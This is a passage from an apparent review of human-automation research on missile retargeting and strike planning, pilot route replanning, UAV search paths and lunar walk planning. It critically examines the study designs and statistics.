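Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a two-screen simulation of this kind. Participants supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to emergent targets while doing secondary tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three performance measures, and their situation awareness also fell.

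New targets arrived every two or every four minutes. According to Cummings and colleagues, the decline at 16 missiles appeared at both rates. They plot results from 13 or 14 people for each number of missiles at each rate. Three such groups account for nearly all 42 participants, so each person evidently supervised one number of missiles at both rates. The results for 12 and 16 missiles therefore come from two small groups of different people, and some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

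In the operator-capacity study, Cummings and Guerlain also found that 70% utilization was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline in performance, and suggested that it could help predict staffing in other systems. They point out that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. The similarity is encouraging, but the study tested only three numbers of missiles, and the threshold may not apply to another display or to a study that counts different activities as busy time.

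The Navy would therefore need more operators. If one person can manage 12 missiles but not 16, a strike with 128 redirectable missiles in the air at once would need about eleven people. A ranked display might reduce that number, since students decided faster with the circles. The capacity study did not test this, since it varied only the number of missiles and the plan for the prototype had left out recommendations.

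In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) had 42 University of Virginia students supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles with or without the matrix, and concluded that it was a useful tool. This supports giving operators a filtered overview of their options, but it isn't evidence for or against ranking those options, because the study only compared having the matrix with not having it.

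They also tried to confirm the earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance, but could not. Students and naval personnel may respond differently to a heavy load. The study may also have been too small to detect a real effect. If each student worked under only one of the six combinations of missile number and display, each combination had about seven students. A limit near 16 missiles may still be right, but the failed check is a good reason not to set crew sizes by the Navy experiment alone.

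### Operators who answered messages first

The capacity experiments also revealed a problem that neither a filter nor a ranking addresses. Cummings reports that many of the 42 Navy participants kept answering chat messages while an urgent retargeting task was waiting, even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them that retargeting came first and that chat queries were their least important task.

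The experimenters used those queries to measure workload and situation awareness. A participant might be asked how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time, or which missile could reach a certain target soonest. The experimenters treated slow replies as a sign of high workload, assuming that people answer messages only when they have attention to spare. By that measure, workload was higher during retargeting than during monitoring, and it rose with the number of missiles. The assumption did not hold for the participants who put the messages first. Someone who answered every query promptly while a target waited would appear to have a light workload.

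The experiment measured situation awareness by the correctness of the replies, but the published accounts of the results conflict. In the 2004 article on chat, Cummings reported no significant difference in situation awareness between levels of workload, citing the manuscript of the operator-capacity study. The published version of that study reports a significant decline at 16 missiles. Both statements could be true if "workload" in 2004 meant the pace of events rather than the number of missiles, or the analysis may have changed before publication. Cummings considered that the queries might not have been sensitive enough to detect a change, or that the chat box might have caused some participants to lose track of the situation. The evidence on situation awareness is therefore weaker than the evidence on performance.

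To test whether the preoccupation with messages hurt performance, Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still responding to a message ten seconds after notice of a retargeting task. Chatty participants had lower overall scores, with a correlation of −0.292 (p = .008). The relation remained in a regression that controlled for the other main variables (p = .015). She called the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original plan.

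The correlation is modest, and part of it arises because the overall score included decision time, so a participant who was still typing ten seconds after the alert had already lost ten seconds. The p-value also looks too low. With 42 people, a correlation of that size would give a p of about .06. The reported .008 fits about 82 observations, which suggests that the analysis treated two sessions from most participants as if they came from different people. The behaviour itself is better established than its effect on scores, since the experimenters saw many participants do the opposite of what they had been told.

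It also limits what a faster display can achieve. The circles helped students choose a missile faster once they were looking at the matrix, but would not help an operator who has not yet turned to it.

Cummings suggested software that would delay messages until the operator was less busy. In the office studies she cites, messages were less disruptive when they arrived between tasks and when they concerned the task at hand. But she saw a danger in letting software judge which messages matter. A conversation about minor weapon faults on another ship may seem irrelevant to a missile controller, but it matters if the controller's own ship fails and someone has to take over its missiles. Retargeting poses a more immediate danger, because operators can correct a ranking only if they know something the algorithm does not, and they may learn it from a message. Software that delayed chat messages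 during a retargeting decision could hold back a warning that the recommended missile was the wrong one.

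## Assigning missiles to missions by hand, jointly or by computer

An operator redirecting a missile in flight picks one missile for one target, but a planner preparing a strike has to assign missiles to many missions at once, and a missile assigned to one mission can't be used for the others. Software can draft the whole plan in seconds. Researchers at the MIT laboratory studied how much of the planning operators should do themselves, while researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, worked on making the software's draft as good as possible.

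### The problem as yes-or-no choices

Let *x*ᵢⱼ equal 1 if missile *i* flies mission *j*, and 0 if it does not. A plan is a list of these values, one for every possible pair. In the simplest version of the problem, each mission needs a single missile and the hard constraints are:

- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every missile *i*, so that no missile flies two missions
- Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every mission *j*, so that no mission uses two missiles
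- *x*ᵢⱼ = 0 if missile *i* lacks the navigation equipment or the warhead that mission *j* requires

The soft constraints go into the objective function, the formula a planner uses to score candidate plans. If *v*ᵢⱼ is the value of sending missile *i* on mission *j*, the best plan is the permissible one with the largest total Σᵢ Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ.

StrikeView, the MIT laboratory's planning display, gave operators a problem of this kind. A mission could require satellite navigation (GPS), a system that compares the target area with a stored image (DSMAC), or both. It also required a penetrating warhead, a unitary warhead with a single charge, or a submunition warhead that scatters small bombs. Boussemart and colleagues scored each finished plan from 0 to 100, giving high-, medium- and low-priority missions weights of 60, 30 and 10. The score also rose with a missile's firing rate, which in this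 task meant its probability of hitting the target, and fell with the number of days until its ship was due in port. A ship about to leave should use its missiles first because the force will soon lose them.

When the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its missile-mission pairs, matching missiles to missions is the assignment problem of operations research. Standard algorithms find the best plan for dozens of missiles almost instantly, so a planner for this simple version does not need to use an approximate method, although the one in StrikeView did.

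### How the Navy's planners solve it

The problem is harder on real ships because a missile's position matters as well as its type. Surface ships carry Tomahawks in vertical launchers, where every four cells form a half-module that can fire only one missile at a time. *Optimizing Selection of Tomahawk Cruise Missiles* (Kuykendall, 1998), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example with three types of Tomahawk.

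| | Missiles in the four cells |
|---|---|
| Half-module 1 | CIII, CII, CII, DIII |
| Half-module 2 | CIII, CIII, CII, DIII |

Suppose an order calls for launching one CIII and one CII together. A simple rule would select the first CIII, from half-module 1, and would then have to select the CII from half-module 2. Both missions get the right missile, but the two remaining CIIIs are then in the same half-module, so the ship cannot fire them together. It can't fire two CIIs together either. If the CIII comes from half-module 2 and the CII from half-module 1 instead, the ship can still launch all six combinations of types that it could launch before.

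The Navy's weapon control system already selected missiles automatically, apparently by a rule like this. Kuykendall had no access to its code, so he inferred the rule from the system's choices and checked his inference with Navy engineers. He reports that crews ignored the automatic selection and chose missiles by hand, which is the reverse of automation bias. A Tomahawk specialist wrote in 1996 that "any one of us can do a better job than it can," and by Kuykendall's account the crews were right to ignore it.

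Kuykendall replaced the rule with an integer program, a mathematical model whose variables must be whole numbers and which a solver can search for the best answer. It planned a ship's missions in less than a second, compared with fifteen minutes or more by hand.

Before each ship selects its missiles, the Tomahawk Strike Coordinator has to divide the strike among the ships. Brown, Newman and colleagues (2005), in *Optimizing Tomahawk Strikes*, write that coordinators did this by hand, with no decision aid or published tactics. A large strike might call for 100 assignments from 250 missiles on seven ships. Some missions need a spare on the same ship as the primary missile and a backup on a different ship, in case the primary fails to launch.

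Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units*, describe the planner that the school built for this job. They interviewed coordinators and senior officers and arrived at eight objectives, in order of importance:

1. Leave as few missile requirements as possible unassigned.
2. Avoid ships that are busy with other work.
3. Use missiles from ships that will soon leave the area.
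4. Leave the remaining ships with similar numbers of missiles.
5. Spread the primary missiles over many ships.
6. Spread the backup missiles over many ships.
7. Avoid using a missile with capabilities that the mission does not need.
8. Keep the force able to launch a strong next salvo.

These objectives were not official doctrine, though Brown and colleagues report that knowledgeable authorities found a similar list acceptable.

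Newman and colleagues had two exact methods for combining the objectives. The hierarchical method finds the best possible value of objective 1, then the best value of objective 2 among plans that achieve it, and so on down the list. Its drawback is that it cannot trade a tiny loss on one objective for a large gain on another further down. The weighted method allows such trades by minimising the sum Σₖ *ω*ₖ*z*ₖ, where *z*ₖ is objective *k* expressed as a quantity to minimise and *ω*ₖ is its weight. Newman and colleagues say that choosing the weights always takes some subjective judgement.

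They also wrote a heuristic that keeps queues of tasks, ships and missiles and reorders them as it makes assignments. On 35 test problems, the heuristic never took more than 16 seconds on a laptop, while the weighted method took up to 69 seconds and the hierarchical method up to five and a half minutes. These two exact methods reached the same values on every objective. The heuristic left no more requirements unassigned than they did, and did worse mostly on objective 4 and those below it. Its speed advantage grew with the size of the problem. For three strikes with more than 150 tasks each, the exact methods took hours, while the heuristic took between 15 and 42 seconds.

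Thirteen of the problems came from two US Third Fleet exercises, where an officer studying at the school had recorded the coordinators' plans. In ten of the thirteen, the coordinator left up to eleven requirements unassigned, though the software could assign them all. The coordinators' plans were also worse on the other objectives, by an average of 5% for avoiding overqualified missiles and 460% for evening out the missiles left on each ship.

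The software had some advantage because it was scored on its own objectives. A coordinator who kept a ship in reserve for a reason outside the formula would have lost points. Still, this advantage would hardly explain so many unassigned requirements. The comparison is good evidence that software beats unaided people at this kind of search, but it did not include coordinators who worked with the software's draft.

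The school nevertheless designed the planner so that coordinators could overrule it. They can assign a task to a particular ship, name the missile, or exclude a ship, and the software plans around their decision. Newman and colleagues list these restrictions under a heading that includes the "whim" of the coordinator. In their experience, planners distrust "black box" tools that they cannot control and find ways to avoid them. One student added a check for simple adjustments that would improve the heuristic's plan, because a planner who spotted a small flaw might stop trusting it. Another student wrote a module that shows the coordinator why a task has no missile and suggests a remedy, most usefully a small shift in launch time. A third version let coordinators make assignments by hand while the software showed how each change affected the whole strike.

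### Three ways of sharing the work

Automatch, the heuristic planner in the MIT experiments, used far fewer factors than MIT's fast method. An operator chose and ranked its criteria before it searched for a plan.

Cummings and Bruni described three interfaces for the task in their 2009 chapter on the HACT taxonomy, which rates how people and computers share the pacing, drafting and final approval of a plan. The interfaces differ only in the second rating, for drafting.

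| Interface | What the operator sees | How the plan takes shape | HACT code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual tables | Full data on missions and missiles, with sorting, summaries and warnings about incompatible pairs | The operator matches missiles to missions by hand | (2, 1, 2) |
| Tables with Automatch | The same tables and an Automatch panel | The operator sets and orders the criteria; Automatch drafts a plan, which the operator can keep, edit or replace by changing the criteria | (2, 0, 2) |
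| Graphical display | A graphical view of the solution, without the raw tables | Automatch drafts a plan from a small choice of criteria; the operator explores how changing them alters it | (2, −1, 2) |

Twenty US Navy personnel who would use such a tool in their work tested the interfaces. Adding Automatch to the manual tables did not significantly change their performance (p = .119). They did worse with the graphical display than with the manual tables alone (p = .011) or with the tables and Automatch (p = .031). Cummings and Bruni concluded that the difference in drafting caused the decline, since the operator set the pace and made the final decision in all three. In their view, people struggled when the automation led the search for a solution.

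The experiment can't isolate the effect of giving Automatch a larger share of the drafting, because the graphical display that did so also replaced the tables with graphics, hid the raw data and offered fewer criteria. An operator who could no longer see a missile's warhead or a ship's return date would find it harder to judge a plan, however it was drafted. Cummings and Bruni acknowledge that trust and the design of the visual display probably affected the results. An experimenter could test the drafting role alone by keeping the tables and editing tools the same and changing only how many criteria the operator may set.

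An experiment at the University of Virginia shows that a display by itself can affect how quickly people assign missions. In *Measuring the effectiveness of an overview display for the mission to launch platform assignment process*, Cushing, Allen and Guerlain (2004) built a tool for assigning missions to ships and trained 32 undergraduates on one of two versions, only one of which had an overview display. Students with the overview made assignments faster and rated their own situation awareness higher, though neither finding shows that their plans were better. Given the gain in speed, it is risky to compare two systems with different displays and attribute a difference in performance to how they divide the work between person and computer.

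The comparison between the manual tables and the tables with Automatch is cleaner, because the operator saw the same data in both. It doesn't support the idea that joint planning produces better plans than manual planning, but it doesn't establish that the two are equal either, since a test with twenty people can miss a moderate difference. The evidence against the graphical display is also a little weaker than it looks. Making three comparisons gives three chances of a false positive, and a common correction would require each p-value to fall below about .017. The difference between the graphical display and the manual tables would meet that threshold, but the difference between the graphical display and the tables with Automatch would not, unless Cummings and Bruni had already corrected their figures.

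A year later, Cummings and Bruni reached a more cautious conclusion in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems* (2010). They again compared three ways of sharing a mission-planning task, probably the same three interfaces, and found that none was clearly best across a number of measures. They wrote that the choice should depend on costs and benefits, including operator workload, how well the tool fits its intended design, and overall mission performance.

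Both conclusions can be true, because one interface may produce worse plans than another and still do as well or better on every other measure. If operators score the same with and without Automatch, a navy would have a good reason to buy it if they find the work easier with it, but if they are just as busy, they may as well use the tables. The 2009 chapter reports only overall performance, so it isn't enough to decide between Automatch and the tables, and it does not show how often the Navy personnel edited Automatch's plans.

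Cummings and Bruni also suggested remedying the graphical display by changing who sets the pace instead of who drafts the plan. They wrote of increasing the level for pacing, but it was already at 2, the fully human end of the scale, so they presumably meant that the computer should take over some of the pacing, for instance by prompting the operator to examine part of the solution. They did not test this.

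### Ninety seconds to make a new plan

Boussemart and colleagues used StrikeView to test whether people rely more on Automatch when time is short. They recruited 18 participants, mostly MIT students, and analysed data from 16 because software faults spoiled the data from the other two. Everyone received $10, and the best performer could win a $60 gift certificate. Each participant completed two five-minute sessions.

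In the calm session, the orders stayed the same. In the pressured session, a message after three and a half minutes made low-priority missions high-priority and vice versa. Participants then had a minute and a half to change their plans. Nine of the 16 did the calm session first, and seven did the pressured one first.

Participants called Automatch more often in the pressured session (p = .01). Boussemart and colleagues sorted the sessions into those with no calls, one call, and two or more. The odds of falling into a higher category roughly doubled under pressure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 3.42. For example, if half of the participants would call Automatch at least once in the calm session, doubling the odds from one to one to two to one would mean that two-thirds would call it in the pressured session. The number of calls did not necessarily double. The confidence interval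 includes both slight and large increases in the odds.

It is less clear that time pressure caused the increase, because the new orders both shortened the time available and made the existing plan obsolete. A participant who called Automatch once per plan would call it once in the calm session and twice in the pressured one without relying on it more. Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference in calls between the first three and a half minutes of the two sessions. This makes it unlikely that one scenario was simply harder, but it cannot separate the effect of a short deadline from the effect of needing a second plan. A third session with reversed priorities and plenty of time to respond could have separated them.

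The finished plans' scores did not differ significantly with and without pressure. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that either the pressure was too mild to do harm or the extra use of Automatch made up for the harm. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every participant had Automatch in both sessions. With only 16 people, a real loss in quality could also have gone unnoticed.

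They also used a tool called TRACS (Tracking Resource Allocation Cognitive Strategies) to look for changes in how participants worked. TRACS reads an operator's mouse actions in overlapping groups of three and classifies each action by its type, such as browsing or selecting, and by how detailed the information was. Three recurring chains of actions covered about 85% of all interactions: making a match by hand, calling Automatch and evaluating its match, and browsing the data before evaluating and selecting an item.

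None of these chains became significantly more or less common under pressure. This is a little odd for the Automatch chain, since participants called Automatch more often, but there were probably too few calls for the change to show up in the chain counts. A three-step chain that ends with evaluating a match also doesn't show whether the participant then accepted or edited it.

In *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization* (2006), Bruni and three colleagues applied TRACS to planning strikes and astronauts' routes across the Moon. In both tasks, they identified clear patterns of behaviour that could be correlated with performance. Such a correlation cannot show whether the pattern produced the good plans or the better planners happened to work that way. TRACS also records only what an operator does with the mouse, so it misses most of the thinking.

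### Participants who refused Automatch and one who edited its plan

Some participants never used Automatch. During training, the experimenters had told everyone that its plans would be correct but probably not the best available. These participants disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm described that way and thought they could do better by hand. Most also said that learning to use it was not worth the effort. The experimenters had the impression that the reversal of priorities affected this group most, because they had to rebuild a carefully optimised plan in ninety seconds. They did not test this statistically.

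Working without Automatch was reasonable for an operator with five minutes and stable orders, but it became a disadvantage once the orders changed. Several participants said afterwards they should have used Automatch at that point but had been under too much pressure to think of it. A planning aid is most useful when time is short, but an operator who has not practised with it may then be too busy to start using it. The participants had little practice. They decided for themselves when they had trained enough, and their higher scores in the second session suggest they were still learning.

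An experienced US Air Force officer took the opposite approach. He was used to planning flights with a computer and accepted Automatch's solution as good enough. Participants who worked this way changed their approach little when the priorities reversed, because they could get a new plan at once. They tried to improve the drafts but usually made only small gains, since they had spent less time with the data.

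The participant who made the best plan in the pressured session said that he trusted the algorithm. After the new orders arrived, he ran Automatch and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. His result shows that a person can accept most of a draft and still improve it within ninety seconds. It does not prove that his method is better in general, because he was one of 16 participants and Boussemart and colleagues singled him out only after seeing the scores.

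### A plan, a reversal and one edit

A small invented example shows how such an edit can work. A planner has three missiles.

| Missile | Navigation | Warhead | Firing rate | Days to port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPS and DSMAC | Unitary | .90 | 12 |
| 2 | GPS | Unitary | .80 | 3 |
| 3 | GPS | Penetrating | .85 | 8 |

The heuristic in this example takes the four missions in order of priority and assigns each one the compatible missile with the highest firing rate. It is simpler than Automatch but has the same kind of weakness, because it never revises an earlier choice.

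| Mission | Requirements | Old priority | First plan | New priority | Rerun | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command bunker | GPS, penetrating | High | Missile 3 | Low | – | – |
| Radar station | DSMAC, unitary | Medium | Missile 1 | Medium | – | Missile 1 |
| Fuel depot | GPS, unitary | Low | Missile 2 | High | Missile 1 | Missile 2 |
| Storage bunker | GPS, penetrating | Low | – | High | Missile 3 | Missile 3 |

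The first plan is the best possible with these missiles. Only missile 3 can penetrate a bunker, so one of the two bunkers must be left without a missile. The weights of the missions the plan covers add up to 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 points.

New orders then reverse the priorities. The old plan is still worth 100 points, but it now uses the only penetrating warhead on a low-priority bunker. The planner reruns the heuristic, which begins with the fuel depot. Either missile 1 or missile 2 could go there, and the heuristic picks missile 1 for its higher firing rate. It sends missile 3 to the storage bunker. The radar station needs missile 1, which is already assigned, and missile 2 can't fly any of the remaining missions. The new plan covers two missions worth 120 points and leaves missile 2 unused.

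A planner can see in the draft an idle missile next to an uncovered medium-priority mission. Moving missile 1 to the radar station and sending missile 2 to the depot raises the total to 150, but the depot now gets a missile with a firing rate of .80 instead of .90. Multiplying each mission's points by its missile's firing rate accounts for this, and the plan still improves from 105 to 126. The edit also uses a missile from the ship due in port in three days.

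The human planner used only information in the two tables, which the computer also had, so an exact method would have found the better plan without his help. The same was true in StrikeView, where the score depended entirely on data the computer held. Once someone had entered the new priorities, an exact program that used the scoring formula would have matched or beaten the best participant. The human planner's edit is evidence that people can repair the output of a weak heuristic, but not that they can improve on a strong automated planner like the one the Naval Postgraduate School built.

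When the planning software is strong, a human edit is useful only if it draws on information outside the software's formula. For example, a human planner might hear that the ship carrying missile 1 has engine trouble and may not reach its launch position. The tables would not show this, so the planner would have to exclude the ship and rerun the software, as Newman and colleagues allow a coordinator to do.

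## Editing a route the computer has drafted

An operator may have information that the planning software lacks, such as that a ship has engine trouble, but it helps only if the operator thinks of it while reviewing the draft. Experiments on route planning suggest that operators are less likely to do so when they are given a finished draft, because people who check a route look at different information from people who build one. The earliest experiments tested airline pilots, and researchers who studied Tomahawks and UAVs later drew on those experiments.

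### Searching for a route and checking one

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues treat replanning a flight as a search. The pilot starts with the aircraft's position, its fuel and the weather ahead, and can change the altitude, speed, route or destination. Most of these changes can apply to just part of the flight, so there are many possible plans. A route with six turning points and three choices at each has 3⁶ = 729 versions, even before counting changes in altitude. The pilot also has to weigh safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort against each other, and some rules are flexible. For example, air traffic control may let an aircraft fly west at an "eastbound only" altitude if there is no eastbound traffic.

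A pilot planning by hand looks at only a few of the 729 routes, but has to compare options at every turning point. Smith and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth in which people planning their errands noticed chances to do one errand while working on another. A pilot who receives a complete route has fewer chances to notice alternatives in this way. He only has to decide whether the route is acceptable, and he may accept one that avoids the storms and leaves enough fuel even if a better one exists. To find the better one, he would have to do the search that the software was supposed to do for him.

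### Thirty pilots and a route between two storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared the two ways of working. Their 30 airline pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool. All three versions showed routes and weather on a map and calculated fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes.

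- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, and each case opened with a finished route that the computer had calculated to avoid all turbulence and precipitation.

The route finder was optimisation software that treated the weather forecast as certain. The pilots thought aloud as they worked through four cases in the same order. The differences between the versions were clearest in the first and third cases.

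| Number of pilots out of ten | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went around it to the north. Most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from the storm than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one navigation point, where these pilots had to zoom in to draw the next leg. The close view showed that the direct leg passed near the storm's forecast position, and some pilots then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved farther north. Of the 20 pilots with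 the other two versions, 18 looked at the whole route on the national map and concluded it was fine.

The computer's route was acceptable in this case, so the pilots who took it made no mistake. But they had not considered whether the forecast might be wrong. The researchers had not considered this either. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would have this effect in general, but did not notice that it applied to their own first case.

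The omission mattered in the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The automatic route went east between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A western route was safer, though it crossed some turbulence. Four of the ten pilots who had the automatic version accepted the eastern route.

Nine of the ten pilots had worked out a route in another direction, more than with either of the other versions, although at least one later review took the 40% to mean pilots who had reasoned little or not at all about the suggestion. Several of the nine rejected the western route because they saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and went back to the computer's route. That route was bound to pass the same test, because the computer had calculated it to avoid turbulence. Like the computer, these pilots didn't take the uncertainty of the forecast into account.

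One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. The turbulence on it reached 29,000 feet, but the aircraft could fly at 33,000. A pilot with the on-request version raised the altitude of a turbulent stretch of the western route and kept it. A single edit like this might have given the pilot who went east the plan he preferred.

There is only weak evidence that the automatic version caused poor choices. Smith and colleagues, reporting on the same experiment, write that one design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but this compares four pilots with one, and chance could easily explain the gap (Fisher's exact test, p of about .30). The one pilot who reached the eastern route by sketching chose each leg for local reasons and never compared east with west. The evidence for a difference in the first case is much stronger (p < .004), and it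 supports the narrower claim that a finished draft changes what pilots think about.

Sketching also led some pilots to choose wasteful routes. In the second case, headwinds made it slower to pass south of a storm, but four of the ten pilots who sketched went south anyway. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group had never looked at the winds. With the other two versions, 19 of the 20 pilots went north. In the third case, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the western one. A draft from the computer protected pilots against such waste, and an airline would meet ordinary headwinds far more often than a forecast that leads the software between two storms.

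The fourth case had no single right answer. The northern route around an isolated storm saved about 2% in fuel, while the southern route kept farther from the storm, which was moving northeast. Pilots using each version of the software were split between the two routes. A pilot who edits the route in such a case may only be more cautious than the software, but a study that scored routes on fuel alone would count the edit as an error.

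### Replanning in less than a minute

Layton's pilots had roughly an hour and a half for four cases. Participants in *Interaction of automation and time pressure in a route replanning task* (Johnson, Kuchar and colleagues, 2002) had far less time. They saw a route on a map, the displayed environment suddenly changed, and they had to move the waypoints before a deadline. The deadlines ranged from 20 to 55 seconds in one experiment and from 20 to 125 seconds in the other.

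Participants worked with no automation or with one of three kinds. The first kind reduced the route's exposure to hazards. The second made the route meet its fuel limit and arrival time at the target, and the third did both. Automation helped most at the shortest deadlines and less as people had more time.

Participants were reluctant to change the most highly automated routes, even when they could have improved them significantly. Automation helped less when participants had more time, but this doesn't show that the extra time made them more willing to edit a drafted route. The advantage of automation would also shrink if people without it used the extra seconds to catch up while people with a draft kept accepting it.

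Johnson and colleagues found that the two partial kinds of automation led to more routing errors than either full automation or none, although designers might expect partial automation to combine the strengths of both. One possible reason is that a route that avoids every hazard looks finished even when it breaks the fuel limit. The person then has seconds to notice the fault and repair it without moving the route back into danger.

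Cummings, Marquez and Roy, in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, cite both of these experiments, along with a 2001 study by Chen and Pritchett of a cockpit aid for planning emergency trajectories. They read the three as evidence that people become complacent and rely too much on automation once software creates the path for them. Layton and colleagues had called overreliance too shallow an explanation for their own results, and the third case supports them. Nine of the ten pilots explored, yet four of the ten still took the poor route, so a designer who blamed complacency and tried to make pilots explore more might not solve the problem.

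### Steering a search for a missing person

The operator can also direct the drafting instead of waiting for its result. Lin and Goodrich (2015), in *Sliding Autonomy for UAV Path-Planning*, built a planner that allows this for wilderness search and rescue. A small UAV with a camera has 60 minutes of flight. One map gives the probability that the missing person is in each place, and another shows how hard it is to see the ground there. Flying over a place collects its probability multiplied by the chance of spotting someone there, and the best path collects the highest total in the hour. For example, if a patch holds 3% of the probability but dense vegetation cuts the chance of detection to one in three, a single pass collects 1%.

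In a method called sliding autonomy, the user can place an endpoint on the map and then drag a slider to set how many minutes the planner may spend getting there. The proposed path changes as the slider moves. A distant endpoint with few minutes allowed forces a nearly direct flight. The planner can search freely when the endpoint is close and many minutes are allowed. After the user approves the segment, the user and the planner continue planning with the remaining time. The planner was a fast search algorithm that finds good paths but not necessarily the best.

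Twenty-six college students used sliding autonomy and two other methods in two scenarios, with five minutes for each exercise. In the manual method, they flew a simulated UAV with the arrow keys. In the pattern method, they joined ready-made spirals, lines and back-and-forth sweeps. The score was the probability collected, as a percentage of the best result any participant achieved in the same scenario. Sliding autonomy averaged 94.6%, patterns 72.8% and manual flying 59.4%.

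The algorithm working alone scored 96.1% in the simple scenario and 78.3% in the complex one, which used a real case of an elderly couple missing in Virginia. Using sliding autonomy, 23 of the 26 students outscored the algorithm in the simple scenario, and 24 did in the complex one. Lin and Goodrich conclude that the human and the software together outperform either alone.

That is true of the conditions tested, but the design of the comparisons favours the joint method. Flying with the arrow keys is a poor measure of what people can plan by themselves, since students had to fly an hour's search in two minutes and many found the keys too sensitive. Students using sliding autonomy also averaged about three attempts per exercise, and only the best counted, so part of their advantage over the algorithm may come from having several paths to choose from.

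A better algorithm reduced the human contribution further. Lin and Goodrich also ran a slower program that improved on the paths of several fast planners. Only 7 of the 26 students beat it in the complex scenario, although 23 did in the simple one. They then gave the original algorithm one endpoint chosen by a person and kept the best of three tries. This version scored 99.5% and 98.6% in the two scenarios, and no more than four students beat it in either. Most students supplied more than one input, and fewer than half said they had ever let the planner work without input.

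As in the missile-assignment task, the students knew nothing that the planner lacked, so the gain came from correcting the planner's hasty search. A real search coordinator might know that the couple disliked steep trails and could quickly use that knowledge by placing an endpoint, but the experiment did not test this.

The claim that sliding autonomy added no workload rests on students' workload ratings, which were 48.9 out of 100 with sliding autonomy, 49.2 with patterns and 61.5 with manual flying. Students also answered questions in a chat window, and missed slightly more than half of them with every method. Lin and Goodrich take this as further evidence that sliding autonomy added no workload. However, students missed the same share of questions in both scenarios, although they rated the complex one about ten points more demanding, so the chat task evidently did not detect a difference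 in workload that they felt.

Students sometimes found the planner hard to direct. If a student placed an endpoint in one region, the planner might route most of the flight through another and reach the endpoint only at the last moment, because that path scored higher. Some students were glad to discover a path they had not thought of, while others used the slider to make the planner follow the route they wanted. Many wanted to change the path after the planner had drawn it, which the interface did not allow, and several wanted an undo button. Although 17 of the 26 students thought sliding autonomy gave the best results, 18 preferred the patterns.

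### When the computer only prices the route

In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the person made the first draft and the computer calculated its cost. The 34 participants, mostly graduate students, planned walks for astronauts on the Moon. They placed waypoints on a terrain map, saw the total cost of the path, and then added, moved or deleted waypoints to make it cheaper. The experiment used four definitions of cost, each built on the one before:

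- Distance: *d*, the length of the path
- Time: *T* = *d* / *v*, where the walking speed *v* depends on the slope
- Metabolic cost: *M* = *R* × *T*, where *R* is the rate at which the astronaut uses energy
- Exploration cost: *E* = *M* × *S*, where *S* is a score for the sunlight

The formula sets *S* at 1.5 when the sun is high and off to the side, and at 5.5 when it is low and straight ahead or behind, the position that makes the ground hardest to read.

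Participants' final paths exceeded the lowest possible cost by an average of 3% for distance, 26% for time and 6.5% for exploration. Cummings and colleagues had expected errors to grow with the number of variables, and were surprised that the time function produced the largest ones. They point out that it was far more sensitive to small changes in the path. In one example, a small adjustment changed a path's time by 26%, while a larger adjustment to the same path changed its exploration cost by only 2.6%. They suggest that the large swings on the cost graph misled participants.

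The scoring could produce much of this result without any difference in how well people planned. If every detour is penalised ten times as heavily on one measure as on another, two equally imperfect paths will receive very different errors. Practice may have contributed too, because participants had already planned three paths by the time they reached exploration. Everyone worked from the simplest function to the most complex, since pilot participants who began with the harder ones did substantially worse. The experiment shows that people can find nearly optimal paths for a complicated formula when software does the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that they optimise complicated formulas better than simple ones.

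It also found that while the computer's costs were accurate, only 2% of the paths participants submitted after editing were worse than their first attempts. For the time function, editing reduced the average error by 27 percentage points. The participants then repeated the time and exploration tasks with cost figures they knew to be inaccurate. Editing made the time path worse for six of the 34, by an average of 17%, and the exploration path worse for 12, by an average of 3%. Most participants still improved their paths or left them about as good, but they could no longer tell reliably which edits helped.

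About three-quarters of the participants made local changes to their first path, and the rest drew entirely new paths to compare with it. The two groups did equally well. A coloured map showing the lowest remaining path cost from every point to the goal made no overall difference either. Participants said they generally began with the shortest route, whichever map they had.

### Why some drafts were improved and others accepted

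These experiments differ in participants, tasks and software, so comparing them can only suggest causes. Lack of time explains some of the acceptance, since someone with 20 seconds to replan has good reason to take the computer's route. But Layton's pilots had many minutes, and four of them still accepted a route between two thunderstorms.

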